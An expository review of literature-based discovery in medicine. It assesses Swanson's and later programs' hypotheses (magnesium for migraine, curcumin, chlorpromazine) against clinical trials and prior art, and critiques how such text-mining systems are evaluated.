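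Reviewers have been cautiously positive about tablets. In 2012, the American Academy of Neurology and the American Headache Society rated magnesium "probably effective" for preventing migraine. The Academy withdrew the guideline in 2015 because of safety concerns about another remedy it covered, the herb butterbur. A 2018 systematic review by Alexander von Luckner and Franz Riederer found only five suitable trials and rated magnesium "possibly effective". The US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense suggested magnesium for prevention in their 2020 guideline, but labelled the recommendation weak. Magnesium is cheap and fairly safe, so a doctor can reasonably suggest it on evidence that would be too weak for an expensive or dangerous drug.

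Controlled trials have therefore tested the hypothesis in patients, and there have been more trials, with more patients, than for fish oil and Raynaud's. Most tested whether extra magnesium helps people with migraine in general. Swanson's claim that a deficiency helps cause migraine is harder to test, and a modest benefit from tablets is only indirect evidence for it.

### New links after magnesium

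In 1990, Swanson proposed that taking the amino acid arginine by mouth may raise blood levels of somatomedin C, a hormone now called insulin-like growth factor 1 that promotes tissue growth and repair. He found five physiological connections between the two. In one, intravenous arginine releases growth hormone, which raises somatomedin C.

The weak point is the step from an infusion to a tablet, because the gut and liver break down much of the arginine a person swallows. The results seem to depend on the dose. In 1993, Emiliano Corpas and colleagues gave eight healthy older men 6 grams of arginine and 6 grams of another amino acid, lysine, every day for two weeks and found no increase in somatomedin C. Two years later, Michael Hurson and colleagues gave 30 people over 65 17 grams of arginine a day, also for two weeks, and their levels rose compared with those of 15 people who took a placebo.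 Swanson was thus apparently right that oral arginine can raise somatomedin C, at a dose several times what an ordinary diet provides. His hypothesis left open whether the rise benefits anyone.

It is less clear that nobody had connected arginine and somatomedin C before. Preiss, Stevenson and Gaizauskas (2015), in *Exploring relation types for literature-based discovery*, found 27 abstracts that mention both, and had to remove them before asking a program to rediscover the link. Doctors use an arginine infusion to test whether a child's pituitary gland can release growth hormone, and they often measure somatomedin C in the same child, so some of these abstracts may well mention both terms without discussing arginine as a supplement. Someone would have to read the 27 papers to settle whether any of them is prior art.

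Two more proposals on the 1996 list were much vaguer. Swanson and Smalheiser noted in 1994 that magnesium helps to regulate excitotoxicity, in which overstimulation damages or kills nerve cells, and that excitotoxicity may contribute to various neurological diseases. They suggested that the effect of dietary magnesium on such diseases "merits investigation", which is so vague that almost no result could refute it. The best-known trials of the general idea gave magnesium infusions to stroke patients. In the FAST-MAG trial, published in 2015, paramedics began treating 1,700 patients with suspected stroke within two hours of the first symptoms. Three months later, those who received magnesium were no less disabled than those who received a placebo. The trial weakens the case for magnesium as a treatment once the damage has begun, but a lifelong difference in diet could still matter.

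The proposal about sleep was easier to test than the one about dietary magnesium, and therefore a better hypothesis, whether or not it is true. Several substances that the immune system releases or responds to, such as interleukin-1, are known to promote sleep and activate phospholipases, enzymes that break down the fats in cell membranes. Swanson and Smalheiser inferred that phospholipases may help regulate sleep. They listed substances whose effect on sleep was especially likely to depend on these enzymes, and suggested several simple experiments.

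### Explanations of links already reported

In the other early papers, someone had already reported the connection between A and C. Swanson and Smalheiser looked for linking terms that might explain it or reveal something the researchers had missed.

In their paper on indomethacin, Swanson and Smalheiser warned that the drug might worsen thinking in Alzheimer's patients. Indomethacin is an anti-inflammatory drug, and by 1995 there was already some evidence that it might protect against Alzheimer's disease, including a small trial by Joseph Rogers and colleagues. Swanson and Smalheiser based their new warning on indications that the drug also interferes with acetylcholine, a transmitter that is already in short supply in Alzheimer's patients.

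In 2008, Daniëlle de Jong and colleagues published a trial in which 51 patients with mild to moderate Alzheimer's were given either indomethacin or a placebo for a year. On a standard test of thinking and memory, patients on indomethacin got worse by an average of 7.8 points and those on placebo by 9.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial showed no sign of the harm that Swanson and Smalheiser feared, but it was small, and a harmful effect on acetylcholine could have cancelled out a helpful one on inflammation. Doctors need to know the net effect, and so far there is no good evidence that it is clearly good or clearly bad.

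Several studies had found that women who took estrogen after menopause were less likely to develop Alzheimer's disease, but nobody knew why. Swanson and Smalheiser suggested several explanations that researchers had not yet looked into. The main one was that estrogen acts as an antioxidant, protecting nerve cells from chemical damage. Christian Behl and colleagues had already reported in 1995 that a form of estrogen protects nerve cells in a dish from this kind of damage, which supported the idea.

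The Women's Health Initiative Memory Study then tested whether hormone treatment prevents dementia. Sally Shumaker and colleagues ran it as two trials in women aged 65 or older who did not have dementia when they joined. In the first, reported in 2003, 4,532 women took either a placebo or estrogen combined with another hormone, a progestin. After an average of about four years, 40 women in the hormone group had probable dementia, compared with 21 in the placebo group. The treatment roughly doubled the risk (hazard ratio 2.05, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 3.48), adding about 23 cases a year for every 10,000 women.

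The second trial, reported in 2004, tested the estrogen hypothesis more directly because it compared estrogen alone with placebo. All 2,947 women in the trial had had a hysterectomy. Probable dementia developed in 28 women on estrogen and 19 on placebo, for a hazard ratio of 1.49 (0.83 to 2.66). This is too uncertain to show that estrogen alone is harmful. But even the most favourable end of the interval is a 17% reduction in risk, which is smaller than the reduction of about a third that earlier observational studies had suggested.

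One explanation for the encouraging results of those earlier studies is that women who chose to take hormones tended to be healthier, richer and better educated than women who did not, and all of these go with a lower risk of dementia. Some researchers prefer another explanation, that estrogen protects the brain only if treatment begins near menopause. Victor Henderson and colleagues compared early and late starters in a trial of 567 women and reported in 2016 that estrogen made no difference to memory in either group. But they measured memory over about five years, not dementia decades later, so their result does not quite settle the question.

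Swanson and Smalheiser could not have detected this problem with their method, because they started by assuming that estrogen and Alzheimer's were associated and then searched for linking terms to explain it. The comparison of unrelated sets of articles showed that there are nearly always plenty of shared terms, so someone who sets out to explain a false or misleading association can expect to succeed. The antioxidant effect may be real in a laboratory dish without affecting who gets dementia.

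Smalheiser and Swanson's work on schizophrenia also began with a reported finding. In 1997, Brian Ross and colleagues found unusually high activity of an enzyme called calcium-independent phospholipase A2 in the blood of people with schizophrenia. The following year, Smalheiser and Swanson suggested in a letter to the same psychiatric journal that a possible reason for this was oxidative stress, an excess of damaging oxygen compounds. Later authors often list the letter as a discovery of a link between the enzyme and the disease. Preiss and colleagues do too, although they also found one abstract from the period that mentions both.

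Other researchers have since confirmed Ross's measurement of raised enzyme activity, but only in some patients. Stefan Smesny and colleagues reported it in 2005 in people having their first episode of schizophrenia, but not in people who had been ill for a long time. These findings don't establish whether oxidative stress causes the rise, whether the enzyme contributes to the illness, or whether a drug that blocked it would help patients.

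### The outcomes compared

| Hypothesis | New at the time? | Tested? | Outcome | Level of confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium deficiency contributes to migraine | No, though most of the proposed mechanisms were | Yes, mainly as a treatment | Mixed, with a modest benefit in some trials | Controlled trials in patients, which disagree |
| Oral arginine raises somatomedin C | Unclear; 27 abstracts mention both | Yes | No rise at 6 g a day, a rise at 17 g | Small controlled trial in healthy people |
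| Dietary magnesium affects neurological disease | Partly | Only indirectly | Infusions did not help stroke patients | None for diet |
| Indomethacin may worsen thinking in Alzheimer's disease | The warning was; the link between drug and disease was not | Yes, in a small trial | No sign of harm or clear benefit | None |
| Estrogen's antioxidant effect explains a lower risk of Alzheimer's disease | The explanation was; the link was not | Yes, for the lower risk | No protection, and more dementia with combined hormones | Cell test for the antioxidant effect; trials contradict the lower risk |
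| Oxidative stress explains raised phospholipase A2 in schizophrenia | The explanation was; the link was not | Partly | Others found the raised activity again, in first episodes only | Measurements in patients, for the link only |

### Why there is no success rate

In a 2023 essay for the OECD, Smalheiser and colleagues estimated that a handful of research groups had published roughly 25 specific hypotheses from literature-based discovery, and wrote that some of these "have been experimentally tested and confirmed". Twenty-five is a small number for a field that was then more than 35 years old. Most of the hypotheses came from the people who develop the methods, not from doctors or biologists working on the disease in question.

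We can't calculate a success rate for the 25 hypotheses because we know only that "some" were confirmed, and we don't know how many were tested. Even if we knew, for example, that 5 had succeeded in tests, 5 had failed and 15 were untested, the success rate among those tested would be 50%, but the share of all 25 that are correct could be anywhere from 20%, if all the untested ones were false, to 80%, if they were all true.

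The 25 are not a fair sample of what the method produces either, because developers write up only the few candidates that look most promising. Swanson also chose his topics by hand, and *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, citing later work by Kostoff, argues that Swanson's early success depended heavily on those choices. Even if every published hypothesis proved correct, that would mostly reflect how well the developers chose.

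Several of the six hypotheses in the table could count as successes, or none could, depending on the criteria. Magnesium for migraine would count if a favourable trial is enough, but not if the idea also has to be new. Estrogen would count if a cell test of the proposed mechanism is enough, but not if the treatment has to help patients.

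## Curcumin, insulin and chlorpromazine checked against earlier work

Swanson chose his topics by hand. By the early 2000s other researchers had written programs that searched much of Medline and ranked the candidates automatically. Three groups used such programs. One proposed curcumin, a substance in turmeric, for retinal disease, Crohn's disease and multiple sclerosis. Another proposed insulin for Huntington's disease, and the third proposed the antipsychotic drug chlorpromazine for an enlarged heart.

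Kostoff, who had also questioned whether fish oil for Raynaud's was a discovery, checked all three. He found earlier papers or patents for every use of curcumin, and specialists told him that neither insulin nor chlorpromazine was worth pursuing. He was mostly right about curcumin. His case against insulin is weaker, and several of his objections to other people's methods also apply to his own.

### How the programs reached their proposals

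Srinivasan, Libbus and Sehgal, in *Mining MEDLINE* (2004), describe an open search that started from a substance and looked for diseases. On 15 November 2003 they retrieved 1,175 records on turmeric or curcumin. Their program gave each index term in those records the weight

TF × log(N/TF),

where N is the number of records and TF the number carrying the term. A term in nearly every record scores close to zero, and so does a very rare one. The program took the ten highest-scoring genes, the ten highest enzymes and the ten highest proteins as linking terms, and retrieved the papers on each. It then added up the weights of the diseases in those papers and removed any disease that already appeared with curcumin. "Retina" came first on the final list and "Spinal Cord" second.

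To turn this single word into a hypothesis, Libbus, a geneticist, read the papers behind it. He found that curcumin suppresses several genes and proteins involved in inflammation, including COX-2 and NF-kappa B, which are active in diabetic damage to the retina. The group therefore proposed that curcumin might help with diabetic retinopathy, inflammation of the eye and glaucoma. *Mining MEDLINE for implicit links between dietary substances and diseases* (Srinivasan and Libbus, 2004) extended the work to Crohn's disease and disorders of the spinal cord, including multiple sclerosis.

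Dimitar Hristovski and colleagues arrived at insulin as a possible treatment for Huntington's, an inherited disease that destroys nerve cells and gradually takes away control of movement and thought. Their rule was to borrow a drug from a second disease with the same bodily change. Some papers reported low insulin in Huntington's patients, as in diabetes, which doctors treat with insulin.

The chlorpromazine proposal came from Wren, Bekeredjian and colleagues (2004), in *Knowledge discovery by automated identification and ranking of implicit relationships*. They searched about 12 million Medline records and linked any two genes, diseases or chemicals that appeared in the same title or abstract. Cardiac hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle under strain, had direct links to 2,102 items and shared at least one linking term with another 19,718. Together these made up 97% of the items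 in the network, so a shared linking term alone was almost no evidence of a meaningful relationship.

They therefore compared the number of shared links with the number expected by chance. In a network of N items, if a linking term B has K_B links and a drug C has K_C, they put the chance that the two are linked at

1 − (1 − K_B/N)(1 − K_C/N).

Adding this up over all the linking terms gives the expected number of shared links. Chlorpromazine shared 1,089 links with cardiac hypertrophy, which the researchers reduced to 824 to allow for accidental mentions. The expected number was 252, so the ratio was about 3.3. Among the 20 chemicals with the most shared links, only endotoxin and morphine had higher ratios, and the researchers excluded both because their other effects would have complicated an experiment. But acetone had a ratio of 2.8 and methanol 2.6, so a high ratio was a weak reason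 to choose a chemical.

### The four checks

Kostoff thought that researchers put most of their effort into producing candidates and very little into checking them. He wanted every proposal to pass four checks, in this order:

1. Papers on the problem. Search Medline and the Science Citation Index for anything that mentions both the disease and the proposed treatment.
2. Citation links. Look at the papers that cite the work on the treatment, at the least, and see whether any of them mention the disease.
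3. Patents. Search a worldwide patent database. This is harder, because a single patent often claims a wide range of uses.
4. Experts. Ask specialists in the disease whether they have met the idea before, and specialists in the treatment whether it could carry over to the disease.

He didn't apply the whole procedure to each case. For curcumin he relied on papers and patents. For the other two he also consulted one specialist in Huntington's disease and two in cardiac hypertrophy, but he doesn't mention consulting any in insulin or chlorpromazine.

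### Earlier papers and patents on curcumin

Since Srinivasan and colleagues collected their data in November 2003, Kostoff looked for work published before then. For multiple sclerosis he found Natarajan and Bright's *Curcumin inhibits experimental allergic encephalomyelitis by blocking IL-12 signaling* (2002), on an animal disease used as a model of multiple sclerosis. At least five papers had cited it by mid-2003. For Crohn's disease he found a December 2002 paper in which Ken Sugimoto and colleagues tested curcumin on mice with inflamed bowels and concluded that it might treat patients with inflammatory bowel disease. The paper's keywords include Crohn's disease.

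Neither proposal was new, then, and in both cases the earlier researchers had gone further, because they had already tested curcumin in animals.

The evidence on eye disease is thinner. In a 2002 paper mainly about another drug, Okamoto and colleagues suggested curcumin as one of three possible treatments for diabetic retinopathy. Kostoff also cites a follow-up paper, but it came out in December 2003, a month too late to count. For inflammation of the eye he cites studies of commercial herbal eye drops, but the drops contain several herbs, so nobody could credit the results to curcumin. A patent filing by Babish and colleagues, public by May 2003, named curcumin for retinopathy, Crohn's disease and some inflammations of the eye. For glaucoma he cites only a Japanese patent on a health drink made from turmeric, seaweed and distilled liquor.

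Kostoff also criticised LitLinker, a program by Wanda Pratt and Meliha Yetisgen-Yildiz. They replied that checking patents was too harsh, since none of these programs had searched them. Kostoff and colleagues answered that a discovery should be new enough to patent, whichever databases its discoverers used. They added that most of the earlier work they found when checking their own proposals was in patents.

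Kostoff is right that a program's choice of database can't make an old idea new. But patents often list many diseases to make a claim as broad as possible, sometimes without experiments to support most of them. The health drink patent mentions turmeric and glaucoma together but gives no reason to believe that one helps the other. Srinivasan and colleagues supported the link to retinal disease with a detailed argument about genes. That argument may have been new even though the idea was not, as with Swanson's eleven connections between magnesium and migraine.

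Kostoff thought the result was predictable. By 2007 Medline contained more than 2,300 papers on curcumin, and over a fifth dealt with inflammation. Such a program will propose curcumin for any inflammatory disease not yet mentioned alongside it, but with so many people working on the subject, they are unlikely to have all overlooked a major disease.

### How index terms hide earlier work

The curcumin program missed these papers largely because it used index terms, while Kostoff also searched the wording of titles and abstracts. Indexers don't assign every term that fits a paper, and new papers aren't indexed immediately. Kostoff and colleagues report that their search words were typically in the abstract but not always among the index terms. Natarajan and Bright's title, for instance, includes "experimental allergic encephalomyelitis" but does not mention the spinal cord.

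Srinivasan and colleagues had noticed part of the problem themselves. Transient ischemic attack, a brief loss of blood supply to the brain, was fifth on their list, and no paper mentioned it together with curcumin. When they searched for "ischemia" instead, they found 17 papers. They also found earlier papers when they replaced "Testes", third on the list, with "sperm". They reported that the links to "Retina" and "Spinal Cord" still appeared new after a search for synonyms, but such a search covers only the words that someone thinks to try.

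Van der Eijk and colleagues had used index terms to map the concepts in 13,423 records, mostly about muscular dystrophy and related conditions. Deafness and macular degeneration, a disease of the retina, lay close together on their map, although no record in the sample seemed to mention both. When Kostoff searched the records' wording as well as their index terms, he found 13 articles in the same sample that did. The group wanted to see whether it could predict links in the whole of Medline from a small sample, not to announce a medical discovery, but some of the links it was trying to predict were already in the sample.

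Missing index terms are most likely to hide earlier work when there is very little of it. Suppose, for illustration, that indexers include each relevant term nine times in ten. A paper about two topics will then carry both terms 81% of the time, so a search for both will miss it 19% of the time. If five such papers exist, the chance of missing them all is about one in 4,000. If only one exists, the chance is about one in five. A program that keeps only pairs of topics with no papers in common will therefore tend to collect pairs that have one forgotten paper, such as Vosgerau's on magnesium.

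The remedy is to check every proposal against the full wording, but this removes much of the benefit of index terms, because each term stands for many phrases and the checker has to search for all of them.

### Later trials of curcumin

Doctors have since tested curcumin in patients, with the best results in ulcerative colitis, which is related to Crohn's disease. *To Fiber or Not to Fiber* reports that several meta-analyses found more patients went into remission when they took curcumin along with the standard drug mesalamine.

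The same review includes only two randomised trials of curcumin for Crohn's disease itself. In the larger, Gilles Bommelaer and colleagues gave curcumin or a placebo to 62 patients who had just had part of the bowel removed. Within six months the disease had returned in 18 of the 31 patients on curcumin and 21 of the 31 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Severe recurrences were more common on curcumin. The other trial had 30 patients and used a form of curcumin that the body absorbs better. A larger share of the patients on curcumin went into remission, but only ten people took the placebo.

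Ken Sugimoto led that second trial, nearly two decades after his mouse study. Hiroyuki Hanai, who had worked with him on the mice, led an early trial in ulcerative colitis. The specialists who first had the idea also tested it in patients, and there is no sign that they needed a program to find it.

A 2021 trial added curcumin to interferon treatment in 80 patients with multiple sclerosis, but too many dropped out for a firm conclusion. Much of the evidence on curcumin and the retina comes from diabetic rats. In several studies described in *Relationships Between Neurodegeneration and Vascular Damage in Diabetic Retinopathy*, oral curcumin reduced inflammation and thinning of the rats' retinas. Curcumin is still not a standard treatment for any retinal disease.

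Good results for curcumin in cells and animals may be a poor guide to its effects in people. The body absorbs curcumin badly, and the compound can interfere with laboratory tests in ways that look like a real effect. Some of the published links that the program combined may therefore be false, and checking for earlier papers would not reveal that.

### Insulin and the reasons for a missing link

Kostoff cites nobody who had proposed insulin as a treatment for Huntington's disease itself. But specialists already knew the disease was connected with diabetes. They had reported abnormal responses to glucose in patients in 1977, and by 1999 they knew that mice with a Huntington's mutation develop diabetes and had treated the mice with insulin. The expert Kostoff consulted explained that the problem in early Huntington's is with releasing insulin, and did not think insulin "a good option" except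 for patients who need it for their diabetes.

Kostoff concluded that two topics can be unlinked because nobody has thought of connecting them or because people have thought of it and seen nothing to gain. Someone may also have tried the treatment, failed and never published, or an earlier paper may describe the link in different words. Most often there is no connection, as with nearly all the random pairs of substances and diseases that Swanson searched for. A search returns no papers in any of these cases. Researchers rarely publish the ideas they dismiss, so someone has to ask them which ideas they have considered and rejected.

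Asking them does not settle the matter, though. Kostoff argued that if insulin had any effect on Huntington's, the people who gave it to the mice would surely have noticed, but they could well have missed it if they were watching blood sugar rather than movement or survival. The expert's explanation is not decisive either, because injected insulin can make up for insulin that the pancreas fails to release. The stronger objection is that Huntington's is caused by a mutation that damages nerve cells, and insulin could correct the diabetes without affecting that damage.

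A later experiment suggests that the connection deserved more attention than Kostoff gave it. In 2009 Bronwen Martin and colleagues treated mice with a Huntington's mutation with exendin-4, a diabetes drug that makes the pancreas release more insulin. The treated mice moved better and lived longer. Exendin-4 also acts directly on nerve cells, so the experiment did not test insulin alone. No trial seems to have tested insulin as a treatment for Huntington's, and the hypothesis remains unconfirmed.

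### Chlorpromazine in mice and in patients

Wren and colleagues tested their own proposal in the laboratory, which few people in the field had done. They gave 18 mice isoproterenol, a drug that makes the heart thicken, and gave eight of them chlorpromazine as well. They used ultrasound to estimate the weight of the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber. It rose by an average of 51% in the mice given isoproterenol alone and 11% in those also given chlorpromazine.

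That is a large difference, but the statistics are weaker than they look. The researchers described the effect as significant on all four measurements, although they reported P < 0.12 for one of them, the thickness of the wall between the ventricles. They also used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the hoped-for direction. This is hard to justify because they thought chlorpromazine might either protect or harm the hearts of patients already taking it. With an ordinary two-sided test, their averages and standard deviations give p-values of about 0.03, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.2.

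The experiment also did not confirm the reasoning behind the proposal. Chlorpromazine had looked promising partly because it blocks alpha-adrenergic receptors, through which stress hormones can thicken the heart, but isoproterenol acts on beta receptors. The researchers called the result "surprising and provocative" and offered several possible explanations, including a change in fluid in the heart that doesn't involve the muscle cells. As in the fish oil trial, the treatment and the condition may be connected by something other than the published links.

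Kostoff's main objection was the risk to patients. Chlorpromazine can disturb the heart's rhythm, and doctors have reported sudden deaths. It can also cause seizures and lasting movement disorders. People with severe psychosis may accept such risks, but safer drugs for high blood pressure already reduce hypertrophy. One of the two specialists told him there was not enough evidence to pursue chlorpromazine for this purpose in humans.

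The side effects may even help explain the high ranking. The program counted shared links whether they indicated benefit or harm, and a drug known to harm the heart will appear in many papers alongside the same terms as heart disease.

All of this counts against prescribing chlorpromazine, but Wren and colleagues had not recommended that. They called their experiments preliminary and hoped the drug might help chemists find safer molecules. The proposal was probably new, since Kostoff found no earlier journal article, only a 2002 patent on a whole family of related compounds for conditions ranging from cancer to cardiac hypertrophy. It was tested in animals, though only in 18 mice, and no trial in patients seems to have followed.

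### Kostoff's own discoveries

Kostoff was promoting a rival method. He wrote that his group had "cracked the code" of literature-based discovery, and in his chapter he claimed hundreds of potential discoveries for each disease it had studied. The group sorted the papers on a disease by theme, searched for substances connected with the main themes, and read through the results without ranking them by frequency.

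Oxidation, which damages proteins in the lens, was one of the main themes for cataract. The group's examples are nearly all antioxidants, including walnut bark, guava leaves and a fungus called *Cordyceps*, which is also proposed as an antioxidant for Parkinson's disease. This looks very much like the fault that Kostoff found with curcumin. An anti-inflammatory substance could be proposed for any inflammatory disease, and an antioxidant plant could likewise be proposed for any disease that involves oxidation. The list for Raynaud's even includes fish oil, which the same report calls an incremental discovery "at best".

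Kostoff proposed cereal fibre for cardiac hypertrophy to show what his approach could do. Diabetic men and women who ate more of it had higher levels of adiponectin, a hormone that limits the thickening of cultured heart cells. Fibre is safer than chlorpromazine, but people who eat a lot of it differ in many other ways from people who don't, and Kostoff had no experiment comparable to even the small one that tested chlorpromazine in mice.

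Others still cited the curcumin proposals as discoveries after his criticism. *What the papers say*, a 2010 review of text mining, lists them as novel uses of turmeric, in the same table as Kostoff's own proposals. One of his proposals is calorie restriction for multiple sclerosis, but in 2004 Ana Esquifino and colleagues had already reported testing calorie restriction in rats, using the same model of the disease that Natarajan and Bright had used for curcumin. By the standard Kostoff applied to curcumin, this proposal was not new either.

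Researchers have since begun to test calorie restriction in people with multiple sclerosis. Kathryn Fitzgerald and colleagues put 36 patients on different diets for eight weeks and reported in 2018 that those who cut calories lost weight and felt better emotionally. Eight weeks is too short to tell whether the disease slows down. Most of the hundreds of other proposals appear never to have been tested at all.

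## Predicting later papers from earlier ones

Because experiments are slow and expensive, most people who build programs for literature-based discovery have tested them against published papers instead. Some check whether a program can rediscover Swanson's findings. Others run a time-split test, which compares predictions from older papers with what newer papers mention. Both methods are cheap and easy to repeat, but they can't show directly that a prediction is true.

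### Finding Swanson's answers again

In an early example, *Toward Discovery Support Systems* (Gordon and Lindsay, 1996) repeated Swanson's search on Raynaud's disease with Medline records from 1983 to 1985. *Literature-Based Discovery by Lexical Statistics* (Lindsay and Gordon, 1999) used word counts to look for hidden connections to migraine, and scored the results by how many of Swanson's linking terms they recovered.

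Thilakaratne and colleagues found that recovering early hypotheses was by far the most common test in the field, usually the ones linking fish oil to Raynaud's or magnesium to migraine. Srinivasan's program Manjal, which also proposed curcumin, recovered five of the early hypotheses.

Finding a famous answer in a program's output reveals little about the quality of the rest. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt (2008) give an example from their own program, LitLinker, in *Evaluation of Literature-Based Discovery Systems*. When they gave it migraine as a starting point, it proposed 545 terms, including magnesium, the famous answer. Someone who didn't already know that answer would have had 544 other terms to consider, and the test provides no information about any of them.

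The researchers also know what they are looking for, so they can adjust a program's settings until the right term appears. The program may then do well on that example and badly on others. Thilakaratne and colleagues point to Arrowsmith, which found several of the early discoveries but missed the link between arginine and somatomedin C, which Swanson himself had proposed.

Preiss and colleagues show that the test can be easy to pass. They compared six ways of deciding whether two terms are related. Three count co-occurrence in the same title, sentence or abstract. The other three use software that parses sentences (SemRep, ReVerb and the Stanford parser) to extract a stated relation, such as "X treats Y". They recovered all seven of the early discoveries they tried with SemRep, and five with each of the other two parsers.

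They did not search the co-occurrence methods' output because there was too much of it. They knew that two of these methods would recover all seven, since any two terms related in a sentence also appear together in it. A method that proposes nearly every pair will therefore score perfectly on this test. Even with SemRep, the papers from 1960 to 1985 produced about 224 million pairs, one of which was fish oil and Raynaud's disease.

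A program can also find the right pair through irrelevant terms. Before Preiss and colleagues merged synonyms and removed unhelpful types of term, the only links between fish oil and Raynaud's were "patient" and "volunteer helper". Blood viscosity, one of Swanson's main links, was missing. A test that only checked whether fish oil was on the list would have counted this as a success.

### LitLinker's time-split test

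Hristovski and colleagues did a small time-split test of their program BITOLA. They ran it on papers about multiple sclerosis from 1990 to 1995 and looked for its predictions in papers from 1996 to 1999. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt then ran a similar but larger test with LitLinker.

LitLinker runs an open search from a disease. Like Swanson and Smalheiser, it keeps as linking terms only those that are unusually common in papers on the disease. As Yetisgen-Yildiz (2006) explains in *LitLinker*, 3,085 Medline records mentioned both migraine and pain in March 2006, while only 196 mentioned migraine and spreading depression, but pain is also common in papers on many other subjects. LitLinker repeats this filter for each linking term and ranks the candidates by how many linking terms lead to them.

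For the test, Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt chose Alzheimer's disease, migraine and schizophrenia:

1. They ran LitLinker on papers published before 1 January 2004 and collected every chemical, drug or gene that it proposed for each disease.
2. They searched the papers published from that date to 30 September 2005 for chemicals, drugs and genes that appeared with the disease there but had never appeared with it before. These formed the answer key.
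3. They compared the two lists.

They scored the comparison with two measures from research on search engines:

precision = correct predictions / all predictions

recall = correct predictions / all links in the answer key

A program can usually raise its precision or its recall by accepting a lower score on the other. Proposing everything gives perfect recall but very low precision, while proposing only the single safest guess may give perfect precision but recall close to zero. Many researchers therefore report the F-measure, which combines the two and is high only when both are high.

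This test is much better than checking whether a program finds magnesium, because it covers every prediction, works for any disease and allows a fair comparison between programs. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt later compared two ways of choosing terms on ten randomly selected diseases, and in a 2009 study they used 100 starting terms.

They also highlighted three of LitLinker's proposals: endocannabinoids (the body's own cannabis-like substances) for Alzheimer's disease, AMPA receptors for migraine, and the gut hormone secretin for schizophrenia. Kostoff checked them as he had checked curcumin and found prior art for all three.

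This raises doubts about the answer key as well as the three examples. LitLinker's test relied on index terms, which can miss links that abstracts already discuss, as they did for curcumin. Yetisgen-Yildiz herself noted that a Medline paper has only about twelve index terms on average. If an indexer first assigned both terms to the same paper in 2004, the test would count an old link as a correct prediction. Nobody knows how many of LitLinker's successes were old links.

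### A worked example

Suppose a program proposes 1,000 links between a disease and various drugs and genes, and 50 of them appear in papers over the next two years. Its precision is 5%. If those papers contain 400 new links in total, its recall is 50 out of 400, or 12.5%.

Whether 5% is good depends on how many links random selection would find. If the program chose from 20,000 drugs and genes, then 2% of them became linked to the disease, and 1,000 chosen at random would include about 20 of these. The program found 50, two and a half times as many. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt recommend this kind of comparison. Here, the chance of finding 50 or more by luck is less than one in a hundred million.

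But a program can beat chance without any insight into the disease. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 drugs and genes are popular research topics, and half of the 400 new links involve one of them. This is quite likely, because a substance that appears in thousands of new papers every year will eventually appear in one about almost any disease. Someone who picked 1,000 of the popular names at random would get about 100 right, for a precision of 10% and a recall of 25%, both twice the program's scores. A fair test should therefore also compare a program with a simple ranking by popularity.

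A later mention also doesn't prove that a link is true. In 2004, Brian Sheitman and colleagues published a small trial of secretin in patients whose schizophrenia had not responded to other drugs. They found no clear benefit over placebo, but their paper still counts as a match because it mentions both secretin and schizophrenia. A paper can also mention a drug and a disease together because the drug causes the disease, or because some patients happened to be taking the drug.

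The opposite error is probably more common. A true link is counted as wrong if nobody studies it before the test ends. If 30 of the 50 links that appeared are true, and so are 120 of the 950 that did not, then 15% of the program's proposals are true. If only 15 of the 50 and 5 of the 950 are true, the share is 2%, though precision is 5% in both cases.

Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt call precision a lower bound, because some predictions counted as errors may still appear in later papers. It is a lower bound on the share of predictions that someone will eventually mention, but not on the share that are true, as the 2% case shows. Precision also depends on how long the researchers wait. If another 30 links appeared over the following three years, precision would rise from 5% to 8% without any change to the program.

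A more awkward problem is that time-split tests count only links that other people later published anyway, normally without having seen the prediction. Literature-based discovery is meant to find links that researchers would otherwise have missed, but a program scores well on these tests by anticipating what researchers were about to do, and one that proposed only true but neglected links would score close to zero.

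### Billions of pairs

Preiss and colleagues ran a much larger time-split test than LitLinker's. They used papers from 2000 to 2005 to generate pairs of terms, and papers from 2006 to 2010 for the answer key. Almost any two terms can appear in the same abstract by accident, so they added a pair to the key only if at least one of the three parsers extracted a relation between the terms from the later papers and none had extracted one from any paper before 2006. The key contained about 1.96 million pairs.

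| How terms were linked | Pairs proposed | Found in the answer key | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same abstract | 14.6 billion | 762,474 | 0.005% | 39% |
| Same sentence | 5.7 billion | 1,104,869 | 0.02% | 56% |
| Same title | 787 million | 1,392,441 | 0.18% | 71% |
| SemRep | 198 million | 1,268,934 | 0.64% | 65% |
| ReVerb | 92 million | 1,068,498 | 1.16% | 54% |
| Stanford parser | 74 million | 885,203 | 1.19% | 45% |

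The paper gives the counts and the F-measure, and the percentages can be calculated from the counts. Preiss and colleagues swap the usual definitions of precision and recall, but this does not change the F-measure because it weights them equally.

The methods that were certain to pass the replication test did worst here. Parsing sentences greatly reduced the number of proposals and still recovered about half of the answer key or more. Preiss and colleagues conclude that parsing makes the output manageable and suggest that an interested user could review all of it. That seems optimistic, because even the Stanford parser left an average of about 2,000 candidates for each starting term. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take two months, and only about one in 84 would appear in the answer key.

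The comparison also favours the parsers, because the researchers built the answer key with the same three tools that they were testing. The result for abstracts is a sign of this. That method proposed more than half of the roughly 27 billion possible pairs of the terms it covered but found only 39% of the key, and random guessing should have done better. This is probably because the method treated a pair as already known if the terms had shared an abstract between 2000 and 2005, while the key counted the pair as new if no parser had found a relation. Many of the pairs that the key counted as new had therefore probably appeared together before.

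Preiss and colleagues also tried a stricter answer key, containing only the 4,106 pairs that all three parsers found in the later papers. The Stanford parser recovered 3,049 of these, or 74%. But it proposed 74 million pairs, so about one in 24,000 was in the key.

### Gaps in the literature

These tests treat a missing link as an opportunity. Peng, Bonifield and Smalheiser examined that assumption in *Gaps within the Biomedical Literature* (2017). They took 20 fields, ten about diseases and ten about biological processes, and looked at the index terms that appeared in more than 1% of each field's papers. They used how common two terms were to calculate how many papers should have both if the terms were independent. They called a pair a gap if they expected at least ten such papers and found none.

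If a given pair of terms is expected to appear together in ten papers, the probability that it appears in none by chance is about one in 22,000. But that calculation assumes that the terms are independent, and many gaps exist because they are not. Some gaps resulted from indexing rules, for example, and others paired terms that make little biological sense together. Only two of the kinds of gap that the researchers described look like real opportunities. One was "low-hanging fruit", an obvious next study that someone could do immediately. The other was a gap between disciplines whose members do not communicate or collaborate.

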